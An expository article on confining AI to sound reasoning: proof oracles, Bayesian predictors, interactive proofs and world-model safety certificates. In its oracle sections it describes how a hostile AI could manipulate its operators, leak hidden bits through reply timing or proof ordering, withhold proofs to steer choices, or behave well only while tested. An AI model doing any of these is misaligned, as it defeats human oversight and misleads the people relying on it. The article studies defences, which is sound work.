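# AI restricted to provably sound reasoning: what proof oracles and Bayesian oracles can guarantee

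## What it means for an AI system to reason soundly

An AI system reasons soundly when none of its steps can lead from true assumptions to a false conclusion. Several groups of researchers have proposed making powerful AI trustworthy by restricting it to such reasoning. Some would require the system to give a mathematical proof with each answer, for a small program to check. Others would accept a proof that an action meets a safety requirement inside a mathematical model of the world, or probabilities that approximate what the evidence supports. Proof in particular is attractive because it does not depend on the good intentions of the AI that produces it. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue in *Provably Safe Systems* that no system, however intelligent, can prove a mathematical falsehood. How much this guarantees depends on what "prove" and "falsehood" mean here. The vocabulary comes from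 logic, computer science and statistics, which do not always use the same word for the same thing.

### Two senses of "oracle"

Most of the proposals concern an oracle, a word with two meanings in this literature (Sarma and Hay, 2017, *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI*). One is a component that another program queries. In the theory of computation, this is a black box that answers any instance of some problem in a single step, without specifying how it does so. In practice, it is an ordinary module, such as Sarma and Hay's example of a computer algebra system, which solves equations and integrals symbolically.

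In its other meaning, used in AI safety, an oracle is a whole AI system that acts in the world only by answering questions (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, *Thinking inside the box*, 2012). Theorists usually imagine it as far more intelligent than any person. The proposals for restricting AI to sound reasoning use the word in this sense. An oracle has no robot arms or bank account, so it can affect the world only through the people who read its answers. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) finds that even a perfectly confined oracle, if skilled enough, could trick or persuade its operators into giving it more control. This risk is the reason for restricting the oracle's reasoning as well as its output.

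A powerful oracle may itself query modules, and an error in a module then becomes an error in the answer. Sarma and Hay show a computer algebra system returning x = 1 as the solution of an equation whose left-hand side is undefined at x = 1, because the system simplified the equation before solving it. For example, cancelling the common factor in (x − 1)²/(x − 1) = 0 leaves x − 1 = 0, so x = 1, but substituting 1 into the original equation gives 0/0 on the left. Cancelling a factor is valid only where the factor is not zero, so a rule that omits this condition is unsound.

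### Proof, soundness and completeness

An axiom is a statement that a system takes as given. An inference rule allows a new statement to be derived from earlier ones; the most familiar derives "B" from "A" and "if A then B". *Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) gives the definition of a proof that David Hilbert formulated about a century ago: a sequence of formal statements A₁, …, Aₙ in which every Aᵢ either belongs to a fixed set of logical axioms or follows from two earlier entries, Aⱼ and "Aⱼ implies Aᵢ". A statement is provable if it is the last entry of such a sequence. Computers can easily handle proofs in this format, but Nesterov knows of no mathematician who has ever tried to submit an article whose proofs keep strictly to Hilbert's system.

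Two properties of a set of rules matter for what follows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Classical Logic* (2000) defines them by comparing what the rules can derive with what is valid, where an argument is valid if no interpretation of its terms makes all the premises true and the conclusion false. Rules are sound if they derive only valid arguments, so that no derivation runs from true premises to a false conclusion. They are complete if they derive every valid argument. Classical first-order logic, the logic of "and", "not", "if", "all" and "some", has both properties. Either one alone is cheap. Rules that derive nothing at all are sound, and rules that derive everything are complete. (Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems concern a different gap, between what is true and what a given system of axioms can prove.)

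Soundness protects the step from premises to conclusion and nothing else. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* has an example that in slightly different words runs:

1. Every toaster is a gold object. (premise)
2. Every gold object is a time machine. (premise)
3. Every toaster is a time machine. (from 1 and 2)

The derivation is valid because line 3 would have to be true if lines 1 and 2 were, and a program that checks derivations would accept it. Philosophers often call an *argument* sound only if it is valid and its premises are true, so they would call the toaster argument unsound. Logicians call a *system of rules* sound if it preserves truth, and the rules used here do. Guarantees about AI reasoning nearly always use "sound" in the logicians' sense, so they cover the rules, and someone still has to check that the premises are true.

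### Why nobody needs to trust the prover

Finding a proof requires a search, because each step can use many different axioms and earlier lines, and most choices lead nowhere. With ten options per step, there are 10³⁰ sequences of thirty steps. Checking a finished proof requires no search, because the checker only has to confirm that each line is an axiom or follows by a rule from earlier lines. Factoring has the same asymmetry. Finding the factors of 8,051 by trying the primes in order takes 23 divisions, but checking that they are 83 and 97 takes one multiplication.

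In practice, checking a proof can be far faster than finding one. A sorting network is a fixed arrangement of comparisons that puts any list of a given length in order, and proving that no smaller network will do means generating candidates and discarding the redundant ones. *Formalizing Size-Optimal Sorting Networks* (2015) describes a search program that recorded a justification for each of about 70 million discards in a 27-gigabyte file. The checker queries this file as an untrusted oracle and tests each justification without doing any searching itself, which makes it several orders of magnitude faster. *Metamath Zero* (2019) describes a proof system designed with the aim of keeping checking time roughly proportional to the length of the proof, with the verifier completely isolated from the prover.

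Because checking is mechanical, the program that searches for proofs does not need to be reliable at all. It may be a neural network that nobody understands or that somebody has tampered with. If its proof is bad, the checker rejects it, and only time is lost. This principle is called the de Bruijn criterion, which *A Survey on Theorem Provers in Formal Methods* (2019) states as the requirement that a small checker guarantee the correctness of all the mathematics in a system. Not every theorem prover meets it, and many in that survey have no separate checker. The checker in HOL Light, a proof assistant, is only several hundred lines of code. Lean, the proof assistant used in much current AI work, has a core checker, called the kernel, of about 5,000 lines, according to *Formally Verified Patent Analysis via Dependent Type Theory* (2026). The kernel only determines whether a proposed proof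 proves a given statement. The patent-analysis system in that paper therefore treats everything upstream of the kernel as untrusted, including Lean's own proof-generating machinery.

When a checker verifies an AI's proofs, people need to trust only what computer scientists call the trusted base, meaning everything that must be right for the guarantee to hold: the checker, the axioms, the definitions and the hardware. *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of formally verified software, reports the logician Robert Pollack's argument that trusting the formal part of a proof reduces to trusting a checker whose source code can be short and readable. Tegmark and Omohundro point out that this is useful for AI safety because people can check a proof from an AI even if they know nothing about its goals.

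### Saying "don't know"

A system that must prove its answers will sometimes find no proof, and it must then abstain by returning "don't know". Failing to find a proof of a statement is not in itself evidence that the statement is false, since the prover may have run out of time.

*Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) defines AI systems as able to abstain, and calls a system "accurate" if it either answers correctly or abstains on every instance of a task. A randomized system fails this standard if it has any nonzero probability of giving a wrong answer. The definition doesn't require the system to prove its answers. It also sets no minimum for how often the system must answer, so a program that always prints "don't know" qualifies.

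Panigrahy and Sharan distinguish this property from trust, which they define as the users' assumption that the system is error-free. A system can have the property even if nobody can establish that it does, and people can trust a system that lacks it, for instance after tests that missed its failures.

### Probability instead of proof

Proof cannot settle most questions about the physical world, and the natural replacement for it is a probability. Bayes' rule specifies how evidence should change that probability from its initial value, called the prior, to its revised value, called the posterior.

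Suppose a factory makes valves and 1 in 100 is defective. A test flags 90% of the defective valves but also, wrongly, 5% of the good ones. The test has just flagged a valve. Out of 10,000 valves, 100 are defective and the test flags 90 of them; of the 9,900 good ones it flags 495. So:

P(defective | flagged) = 90 / (90 + 495) ≈ 0.15

The evidence has raised the probability of a fault from 1% to about 15%, so the valve is still probably fine. If a second, independent test of the same kind also flags it, the same calculation with 15% as the new prior gives about 77%.

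The prior plays much the same role here as the premises in a proof. Someone who believed that 1 valve in 10 was defective and applied Bayes' rule just as correctly to the first test would arrive at 67%. Neither calculation contains a mistake, but if the factory's true rate is 1 in 100, the 67% figure is badly wrong.

Checking calibration is one way to detect such an error. Probabilities are calibrated if about a share p of the claims given probability p turn out to be true. Of the valves given a 15% chance of being defective, for example, about 15 in 100 should be defective. Panigrahy and Sharan apply the idea to computer programs: if a system gives programs of some kind a probability p of halting, about that share of them should halt. But calibration alone, like soundness alone, is easy to achieve. A system that ignored the test and assigned every valve the 1% base rate would be perfectly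 calibrated but of no use to an inspector.

A proper scoring rule measures both things. It grades forecasts so that the forecaster gets the best expected grade by reporting the true expectation. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the common example of minus the squared error. In the factory, the blanket forecast of 1% has an average squared error of 0.0099. Forecasts that use the test reduce it to 0.0086, a small gain because defective valves are rare.

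### Three things "cannot give incorrect answers" might mean

Put the question to an oracle: is this flagged valve defective? What it may reply depends on which promise its designers have made.

Calling an oracle sound may mean that it never asserts what does not follow from its premises. Sound rules and a proof checker guarantee this, and the toaster argument also meets this standard. If one of the premises is "every flagged valve is defective", an oracle asked whether a flagged valve is defective may answer yes with a flawless proof, and the answer will be false about 85 times in 100.

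A much stronger guarantee is that the system never asserts a falsehood. The oracle would then have to abstain in the valve example, because a single test does not settle the matter. Sound rules are enough for this guarantee only if every premise is also true. They are not strictly necessary, since a system that looked up its answers in an infallible table would make no errors even though it derived nothing. Tegmark and Omohundro's claim that no AI can prove a mathematical falsehood relies on true axioms as well as sound rules. Hardly anyone disputes the axioms of mathematics, but someone has to check premises about a factory by inspecting it.

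Or the designers may have promised only that the oracle is never more confident than the evidence allows. If it then answers "15%", the promise holds whether or not the valve turns out to be defective. It would take a long run of cases to refute the promise. The promise also depends on the prior, which Bayes' rule does not supply, because the prior affects how much confidence the evidence allows.

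### Correct, honest, safe

An answer is correct if it matches the facts, and honest if it reports what the system itself takes to be true or probable. Its safety depends on what happens after it is given. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) define "honest", for a system that works with probabilities, as calibrated, fair and non-strategic. The prior, the kind of model and the data determine such a system's output, and preferences about the answer's effects have no influence on it. The paper states that an honest system can still be mistaken because of a bad prior, too little data or too little computing power.

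The valve can pull all of these apart. Say it is in fact defective, and it sits in a chemical plant. An oracle that works out 15% and reports "probably fine" is honest and incorrect. Another works out the same 15% but announces "defective", because a stoppage at the plant would serve some goal it has acquired; it is correct, by luck, and dishonest. A third has better data. It reports truthfully that the valve is defective and will burst above a certain pressure, and the person asking wants an explosion. That answer is correct, honest and unsafe. (An oracle that lied about a good valve and got it replaced would have done no harm beyond the price of a valve.)

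Bengio and colleagues' guarantee covers harm from hidden goals in the predictor, but not honest mistakes or deliberate misuse by people. Their design also withholds a prediction when releasing it would raise the estimated probability of harm too far, so a "don't know" from such a system may not be due to ignorance.

### Four positions

The strictest standard for sound reasoning is to accept only proofs. Under this standard, an oracle outputs a statement only after a checker has accepted a proof of it. The most extreme case is the Zermelo-Fraenkel oracle, a hypothetical AI that is allowed only to prove preselected theorems from the standard axioms of set theory.

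Tegmark and Omohundro want proofs to govern actions as well, including those of drones and laboratory machines. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues generalize this position in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Their approach requires a world model that describes how the AI affects its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that certifies that the system meets the specification. The certificate may be a strict proof or an upper limit on the probability of harm, and it holds relative to the world model.

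Bengio and colleagues take the Bayesian position. Their proposed system, Scientist AI, would estimate how probable a statement is given the evidence. It could therefore address questions that proof cannot settle, but it would sometimes be wrong.

Sceptics doubt all of these. They think the difficulty and the danger lie in the inputs rather than the inference itself: the premises, the world model, the prior, and the translation of a human concern into a formal statement. Dalrymple and colleagues partly agree. They concede that neither "harm" nor "causation" is easy to formalise in general, and they suggest using several safety specifications at once because a single adequate one is so hard to write.

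## Answering only with proofs that a machine has checked

Supporters of a proof oracle, which answers only with machine-checked proofs, do not rely on the AI inside it having good intentions. They argue that even a brilliant, hostile AI could affect the outside world only by causing the oracle to output a provable answer or nothing. The AI safety theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky arrived at the strictest version of this design by elimination, in a dialogue between the characters Alice and Bob.

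### The Zermelo-Fraenkel oracle

Alice starts by proposing an AI that only answers questions. Bob objects that "answer questions and do nothing else" is itself a goal, which the designers would have to formalise and keep stable, so the AI is only as safe as their ability to do that. He also counts the cost of the restriction. An AI that acts in the world might protect people from other dangerous AIs, which an oracle cannot do directly, so a tiny gain in safety would not be worth the loss. (An oracle that wrote the code for such an AI on request would be just as useful, but no easier to make safe.)

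Alice then tries to confine the AI. She seals the computer in a chamber on the Moon, with no robot arms and a single radio link for the answers. Bob points out that the currents in its transistors affect the radio waves leaving the chamber, and that a far more intelligent mind might be able to use this. She runs the AI inside three layers of simulation and tells it nothing about its hardware. Bob says it can still manipulate the people who read its answers. She decides not to tell it about people either, but it could infer a great deal from its own code. She limits the answers to a few bits. Bob notices that the AI can still vary when it replies, so she fixes the time of the reply.

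By this point the AI can output only a few bits, and Bob asks what use they could be. Alice suggests asking which of two policies is better for getting the world out of danger from AI. This loses the safety she has gained, because nobody can check the answer. If the AI's goal is for a later, hostile AI to take over, it can use a one-bit answer to name whichever policy makes that more likely.

Her last proposal is the Zermelo-Fraenkel oracle, an AI that tries to prove theorems people have chosen in advance. It sends its proofs to a verifier, which outputs 0 or 1 and is then destroyed with thermite. Bob agrees that the complete system might work.

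The verifier's one bit is safer than the bit about policies, though both are the same length, because a 1 from the verifier means that a proof exists (provided the checker has no bugs), whatever the AI's goals. The AI also did not choose the question, and no human reads anything it wrote, which removes the danger of persuasion that Armstrong and O'Rourke saw in even a perfectly confined oracle.

### What "not proved" can mean

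Suppose mathematicians give the oracle Goldbach's conjecture, which holds that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If the verifier outputs 1, they can rely on the conjecture. If it outputs 0, the conjecture may be false, true but unprovable from the axioms, or provable but too hard for this AI. The AI may also have found a proof and withheld it. The mathematicians can't tell from the output which of these is the case.

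Submitting the negation as well helps somewhat. The verifier can then report "proved", "refuted" or "neither", and a refutation is as reliable as a proof. But "neither" could still mean either that the problem is hard or that the AI is uncooperative.

*Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI*, an essay that develops Alice's idea, treats withholding proofs as a potentially fatal obstacle. For example, engineers might ask an AI to prove that design A meets their safety specification, and then ask the same about design B. The AI could prove both, but it prefers B because of a property that the specification does not mention, so it returns a proof only for B. This steers the engineers to B without giving them a false answer.

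The essay suggests some defences. People can stop using an AI that they suspect of withholding answers, or run several AIs on problems of graded difficulty and look for failures that don't fit an AI's other results. The second defence requires them to predict how hard each problem is, which they usually can't do for open problems. They can also decide beforehand which question will follow each possible response, so that a refusal cannot draw them into a plan they had not considered. But then they need a plan good enough to carry out with the answers, and finding such a plan is much of what they wanted the AI to do.

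### How much the prover can choose

Information theory gives a way to measure the freedom that remains. A channel that can carry N distinguishable messages carries at most log₂ N bits each time someone uses it. For one theorem:

- proved / not proved: log₂ 2 = 1 bit
- proved / refuted / neither: log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits

Twenty theorems with two outcomes each allow 2²⁰ patterns of response, a little over a million.

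These are upper limits, and the AI has less freedom than they allow. It cannot make the verifier output 1 for an unprovable theorem, so its only choice is whether to submit a proof it has found. Adding the third outcome does not let it choose between "proved" and "refuted", because no statement has both a proof and a refutation if the axioms are consistent. Users learn more from the three-way version, but the AI still controls at most one bit per theorem.

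Careless engineering can undo this. If the verifier reports as soon as it finishes, and observers can tell one second from the next, the timing can leak information. A one-hour limit allows 3,600 possible times plus no answer, or about 11.8 bits. *Pivotal acts* proposes preventing this leak by holding back every output until the time limit has passed. The sandbox around the AI must also guarantee that there are no other such leaks.

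Releasing the text of the proof lets the AI communicate much more. A theorem has many valid proofs, and the checker accepts any of them. If a proof contains ten lemmas that do not depend on one another, the AI can arrange them in 10! = 3,628,800 orders, so its choice of order can carry 21.8 bits. If 200 of the steps can each be written in either of two equivalent ways, they can carry another 200 bits, enough for a hidden message of 25 ordinary characters. Beyond these trivial variations, the AI can also choose between different methods of proof, which influences what its readers learn.

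### Interactive proofs and the IP-oracle

Engineers who want a design need the design itself, not just confirmation that one exists. *Pivotal acts* therefore looks for a way to get long answers out of the box without letting the AI influence their content.

The essay calls the one-bit system an "NP-Oracle", after the class of yes-or-no problems in which a certificate lets anyone quickly check a "yes". For example, if the question is whether some route through fifty given cities is shorter than 5,000 kilometres, the certificate for a "yes" is such a route, which anyone can check by adding up the distances. There is no known certificate of manageable length for a "no", because that answer is a claim about every possible route.

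An interactive proof can also confirm a "no". The verifier asks the prover a series of questions, some of which depend on coin tosses that the prover cannot see. In a familiar illustration, a seller tells a colour-blind buyer that one of two otherwise identical socks is red and the other is green. The buyer shows the socks, puts them behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether he swapped them. If the socks are the same colour, the seller can only guess. The chance of guessing right twenty times in a row is 1 in 1,048,576, so twenty correct answers in a row give the buyer excellent evidence that the colours differ.

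Private coin tosses greatly expand what a weak verifier can check. A deterministic verifier can check only problems in NP, even if it can question the prover. Adding randomness lets it check every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that some algorithm can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. This result, written IP = PSPACE, covers perfect play in many generalised board games. However, "proved" now means "proved except with a tiny probability of error", which the verifier can shrink by asking more questions.

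In the "IP-Oracle", the AI plays the prover and only the verifier's result leaves the box. Users can then extract a whole design through yes-or-no questions:

1. Is there a valid design shorter than 512 bits? Than 256? If nobody would accept a design longer than 1,024 bits, about ten such questions find the length of the shortest.
2. Is there a valid design of that length that starts with 0? If not, it starts with 1. Then the same for the second bit, and so on to the end.

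The answers spell out the shortest design, with ties broken by dictionary order. Only one design fits that description, so the users can receive a thousand bits without the AI having chosen any of them. The AI can still refuse to continue partway, but if users throw away every incomplete design, its only choice is again between giving the whole design and giving nothing.

*Pivotal acts* notes that no AI could solve every problem in PSPACE. It leaves open how much extra work the protocol would require of the prover, and that extra work could make the method useless in practice. The essay credits a very similar idea to Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, who described an AI running under encryption. *Provably Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Interactive Proofs* (2021) applies the same branch of mathematics to a different danger, that a first generation of AI rapidly triggers a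 succession of far more capable ones.

### Models that learn to prove their answers

Developers normally measure a model's accuracy as an average over many inputs, which tells a user little about any single answer. The computer scientists Amit, Goldwasser, Paradise and Rothblum have applied interactive proofs to machine learning. In their approach, a self-proving model must also prove to a fixed verifier that each answer is correct.

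A self-proving model comes with a strong guarantee about the verifier and a weaker one about the model. For every input and every model, even a hostile one, the verifier has at most a small probability of accepting a wrong answer. The guarantee about the model holds only on average. On an input drawn from the kind of data it was trained for, a good self-proving model will, with high probability, give the right answer and get the verifier to accept it. If training goes badly, users get fewer accepted answers but no more false ones.

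The greatest common divisor, which the four authors use as their test problem, makes a good example. Asked about 252 and 198, a model answers 18 and adds the numbers 4 and −5. The verifier checks that 18 divides both inputs, and that

4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 1,008 − 990 = 18.

Any number that divides both 252 and 198 must also divide the left-hand side, which equals 18, so no common divisor can be larger than 18. If the model answered 36, it would fail the first check, since 36 does not divide 198. If it answered 9, it would pass the first check but fail the second, because every integer combination of 252 and 198 is a multiple of 18. The whole exchange consists of a single message from the model to the checker.

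Training can use the verifier too. One method has the model imitate records of conversations that ended with the verifier accepting. Another has the model make its own attempts and reinforces those the verifier accepts. Neither method changes the verifier.

### Building an oracle from existing mathematical software

Long before language models could write research mathematics, Sarma and Hay asked which existing programs might be developed into a mathematical oracle. They chose computer algebra systems and proposed joining them to proof assistants. They rejected general question-answering systems such as IBM's Watson because these combine such varied and changeable technologies that a rigorous analysis of one would be of little use in understanding the next.

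Proof assistants and computer algebra systems complement each other. For example, neither Isabelle, a proof assistant, nor Maple, a computer algebra system, could prove alone that n⁵ ≤ 5ⁿ for every whole number n from 5 upwards. Isabelle can set up a proof by induction, which shows that the claim holds for 5 and that if it holds for one number it holds for the next. Maple can expand (n + 1)⁵ into the terms that the induction needs.

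But Maple returns results without proofs, and algebra systems are wrong in some special cases. They usually give the integral of xⁿ as xⁿ⁺¹/(n + 1), which divides by zero when n = −1, although the integral is then ln x. If the proof assistant accepts such results without proof, the entire algebra system becomes part of the trusted base.

Sarma and Hay sort attempts to combine theorem provers with computer algebra systems by how much the prover relies on algebra results it hasn't checked. Some developers build a theorem prover on top of an algebra system, which is convenient but no sounder than the algebra system alone. Others connect existing programs through a common language or an improvised bridge. Kaliszyk and Wiedijk's HOLCAS instead builds the algebra system inside a proof assistant, which proves every simplification correct. Its results are as trustworthy as the proof assistant, but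 extending it to match commercial algebra systems would mean redoing many hundreds of person-years of work.

Sarma and Hay suggest, as an easier measure, flagging each step that relies on computer algebra and attaching a rough degree of confidence to it. That may be good engineering, but the resulting oracle would no longer be a proof oracle. They also suggest a proof checker for the combined system, which suits a proof oracle better. If the finished proof justifies every step, Maple stays outside the trusted base like any other part of the prover.

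### Bob's objection

Bob agrees that the Zermelo-Fraenkel oracle might be safe, but he says it is useless. Alice replies that they could ask it whether the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, is provable. Bob asks how that would save the world.

He concedes that such a box would put certain fields of mathematics decades ahead, but says it would have advanced AI research at his own institute, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, by only a week or perhaps a month. Researchers there almost never have an exact theorem whose truth is the only open question; most of their work is thinking up the theorem. If Alice lets the AI suggest theorems instead, she again gives it many ways to influence what people build.

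*Pivotal acts* is more hopeful but meets the same difficulty. According to the essay, an IP-oracle could clearly find proofs, design software and hardware to a specification, and discover security holes. These abilities would bring a great deal of money and power, but they would not be enough to prevent some other AI from causing a catastrophe. Designing molecular machinery might be enough, but the essay leaves open whether anyone could write the mathematical specification for it.

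### The evidence from 2026

AI systems have since produced enough research mathematics to make part of this dispute testable. None of them was a proof oracle in Alice's sense, because OpenAI, the company behind the best-known results, published long texts that its models had helped write. The results are evidence about how useful machine-checked proofs are, but provide little evidence about whether anyone could confine a hostile prover.

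In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented solutions to, or substantial progress on, ten open problems, including sphere packing and the hardness of a lattice problem that matters for cryptography. The company estimated that finding them cost roughly $2,000 in total at its public prices. The model first found an argument, people wrote it up with the model's help, and the model then formalised each of the ten in Lean, so outsiders could recheck the proofs. The technology company noze wrote in *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) that it had no standing to judge the mathematics but could still say something about how it was guaranteed.

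According to Scientific American, outside experts said that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them, which contradicted the company's claim that the problems had seen no progress for a decade. Proof checkers don't examine citations or claims about a problem's history, so even a correct proof can be presented with errors of this kind.

#### The Navier-Stokes claim

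The Navier-Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. Whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down has been an open question for about 90 years, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for the answer. On 8 September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that such a flow can break down, with a written proof and a formalisation in Lean. About 10,000 AI agents had worked on the problem. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes the company's timetable of 88 hours to reach a solution and 17 more for GPT-6 Astra to formalise and verify it.

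The solution is a vortex that spirals towards a point and speeds up without limit as it shrinks, while its total energy stays finite. Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?* explains that a smooth external force acts on the fluid throughout. The official problem consists of four statements, A to D, and proving any one of them would settle it for the purposes of the prize. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that the company claims C and D, the statements that a forced fluid can break down. The proof needs the force because it starts from a fluid at rest, which would otherwise stay at rest. C and D do not settle what an unforced fluid can do. The Lean check covers only the statement as formalised.

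Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported that the check gave mathematicians confidence in the result, but described its importance as conditional on further scrutiny. The Clay Institute had not accepted the proof a day after the announcement, according to TekCrispy's *OpenAI Says 10,000 AI Agents Solved a Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), and OpenAI says it does not intend to claim the prize. The loudest controversy has been over credit. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, two mathematicians who had spent almost a year on the problem, alleged that OpenAI had gained access to their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denies this.

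#### The October manuscripts

The 6 October release was far larger and less thoroughly checked. It contained 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results came with a Lean formalisation. OpenAI called the manuscripts raw research data and warned that unformalised results might contain errors.

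OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts within a day of releasing them, because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction on which the other two depended (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). In a formal proof, the checker would reject the line containing such an error. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI also corrected 14 more, which had faults in their citations or hypotheses as well as in their proofs and stated results. A checker would have caught the bad proofs, but it cannot check whether a hypothesis is the one mathematicians intended or whether a citation is missing.

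Those 17 manuscripts are about 2% of the release. The true share with errors is probably higher, since experts found these early and few people can have read all 722. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that he expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the majority, which have no Lean proofs. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* adds that the independent panel of mathematicians the company consulted has not endorsed the findings.

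The flood of manuscripts strengthens Alice's case in one respect. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by the company's ChatGPT Pro service, whereas expert review of a major theorem can take months or years. Human referees cannot keep up with that pace, so a result with a machine-checked proof is worth much more than one without.

It also shows how much users would lose under her strictest rule. A Zermelo-Fraenkel oracle given statement C would have returned a 1 and destroyed the vortex. Mathematicians want to know why a theorem is true, and they cannot always learn this even from the full text. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague could not understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems.

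The ambiguity of "not proved" arose here too. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems and published only the results it judged significant. Outsiders cannot tell which of the other problems the model failed to solve and which it solved in ways the company found uninteresting. Sutherland has asked for the list of failures, which would at least help people judge what a failure means.

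Bob was right to concede that a proof machine could carry mathematics a long way, and nothing in these releases refutes his doubt about its usefulness against the dangers of AI. But they give some reason to question his claim that thinking up theorems is the hard part to hand over to AI. Several mathematicians told Scientific American that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of some of the October problems, because the problems were so specialised or so contrary to expert opinion. They suspect the model posed those problems itself. OpenAI did not respond on that point. If the mathematicians are right, AI can already do some of the work that Bob considered most valuable, and a proof oracle would not be allowed to do that work if people had to fix its theorems in advance.

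## Proving that an answer or action is safe in a model of the world

Bob objected that proving theorems with the Zermelo-Fraenkel oracle would not save the world. Tegmark and Omohundro want AI to prove theorems about drones, DNA synthesisers and power grids, which engineers already describe with equations. If "this drone stays outside the airport" follows from those equations, it is a theorem, and an AI can try to prove it.

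### No proof, no action

Tegmark and Omohundro would let people accept a plan from an AI they distrust if the plan comes with a proof that it is safe. They would allow this because even a hostile AI cannot prove a falsehood from true axioms, and checking a proof takes little computation. The AI may write the plan and the proof but not the checker, and people keep control of what "safe" means.

In 1998, the computer scientist George Necula proposed "proof-carrying code", a program that arrives with a proof that running it will meet certain conditions. Tegmark and Omohundro would extend this idea to physical devices. Secure hardware, which they call a provable contract, would control the device and block any action that lacked a valid proof.

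Tegmark and Omohundro apply proofs of safety to a scenario in which a terrorist group uses AI to design a virus, hires a laboratory to make it and spreads it with drones. The design software, the chips that run it, the DNA synthesiser and the drones would each need a proof of safety before they worked, so any one of the four checks could stop the attack without every AI having to be well behaved. But a group with an old synthesiser and a home-made drone would bypass two of the checks, so the scheme depends on global hardware standards, which Tegmark and Omohundro call for.

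They also argue that nothing weaker than proof is enough. Gödel's completeness theorem implies that any statement true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. Computers have finitely many states, so if no proof of a safety property exists, there must be a way to violate it, and a powerful AI may find it. This is right about a fully described computer, but its practical use is limited because a safe system may have no proof short enough for anyone to find.

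Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing, the obvious alternative to proof, can miss serious failures. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, but users got round its safety measures within a day of its release. A deceptive AI could also recognise a test and behave well until it was over.

### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues divide the work of a safety guarantee among three components:

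- The **world model** takes an output of the AI and returns what could happen as a result. This may be one outcome, a set of outcomes or a probability for each.
- The **specification** takes those outcomes and returns whether they are acceptable. It may instead set a limit on how probable an unacceptable outcome can be.
- The **verifier** takes the AI system, or a single output, together with the other two components. It returns a proof, an upper limit on the probability of a violation or, in weaker versions, an estimate of that limit that improves with more computing power.

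Without a world model, a verifier can check only how outputs relate to inputs. It can check a rule such as "never print this formula," but checking "never give advice that gets someone poisoned" requires a description of people and poisons, because that rule is about what happens after the output.

The world model does not have to be as sophisticated as the AI. The rules of chess are much simpler than a program that plays chess well, and Dalrymple and colleagues hope the same is true in other domains, though they call this an empirical question. Where the model cannot predict something, such as what a person will do, it can include a set of possible behaviours, and the verifier must show that the plan is safe for all of them. A larger set makes it harder for any plan to pass.

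### A certificate for a water tank

Suppose an AI designs the controller for a 1,000-litre water tank. Customers draw between 20 and 50 litres a minute. The pump adds 60 litres a minute when it is on, but it responds late: the level at the start of one minute determines whether the pump runs during the next. The world model is therefore

next level = level + pump − demand, with pump = 0 or 60 and 20 ≤ demand ≤ 50.

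The range for demand is the disturbance bound. The model doesn't assign probabilities to the values in this range, so customers might draw 50 litres every minute forever. Under the specification, the level must always stay between 100 and 900 litres.

A tank starts at 500 litres with its pump off. The AI proposes running the pump whenever the level a minute earlier was below 500 litres.

It is not enough to check that the level is within the limits now. A tank at 100 litres with the pump off meets the specification, but a minute later it won't. The AI has to find an invariant, which is a set of states that the tank can never leave once it is inside. It submits this one as its certificate:

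- pump off: between 450 and 580 litres
- pump on: between 400 and 540 litres

The checker confirms that the starting state is in this set and that every state in the set meets the specification. It then confirms that no permitted demand can take the tank out of the set within a minute, which requires four cases:

| Pump now | Level now | Level a minute later | Pump then | Range the certificate allows |
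|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | 450 to just under 500 | 400 to 480 | on | 400 to 540 |
| off | 500 to 580 | 450 to 560 | off | 450 to 580 |
| on | 400 to just under 500 | 410 to 540 | on | 400 to 540 |
| on | 500 to 540 | 510 to 580 | off | 450 to 580 |

All four cases pass, so the tank will always stay within the limits as long as customer demand stays within the stated range. Testing could not establish this, because it could never cover every sequence of demands.

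Suppose the AI now proposes lowering the threshold to 150 litres to keep less water in the tank. Seven minutes of maximum demand take the tank from 500 litres to 150, and the next minute takes it to 100. The pump is still off, because the earlier level of 150 was not below the threshold, so another minute takes the tank to 50. This breaks the lower limit, so no valid certificate exists for this controller, and the checker will reject any set the AI submits. Testers who never saw demand above 25 litres a minute would have found nothing wrong, because the level would never have dropped below 100.

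The checker can also reject an incorrect certificate for a safe controller. If the AI had claimed that the original controller keeps the level between 450 and 550 litres, the checker would reject the claim, because a tank at 450 with the pump off can fall to 400.

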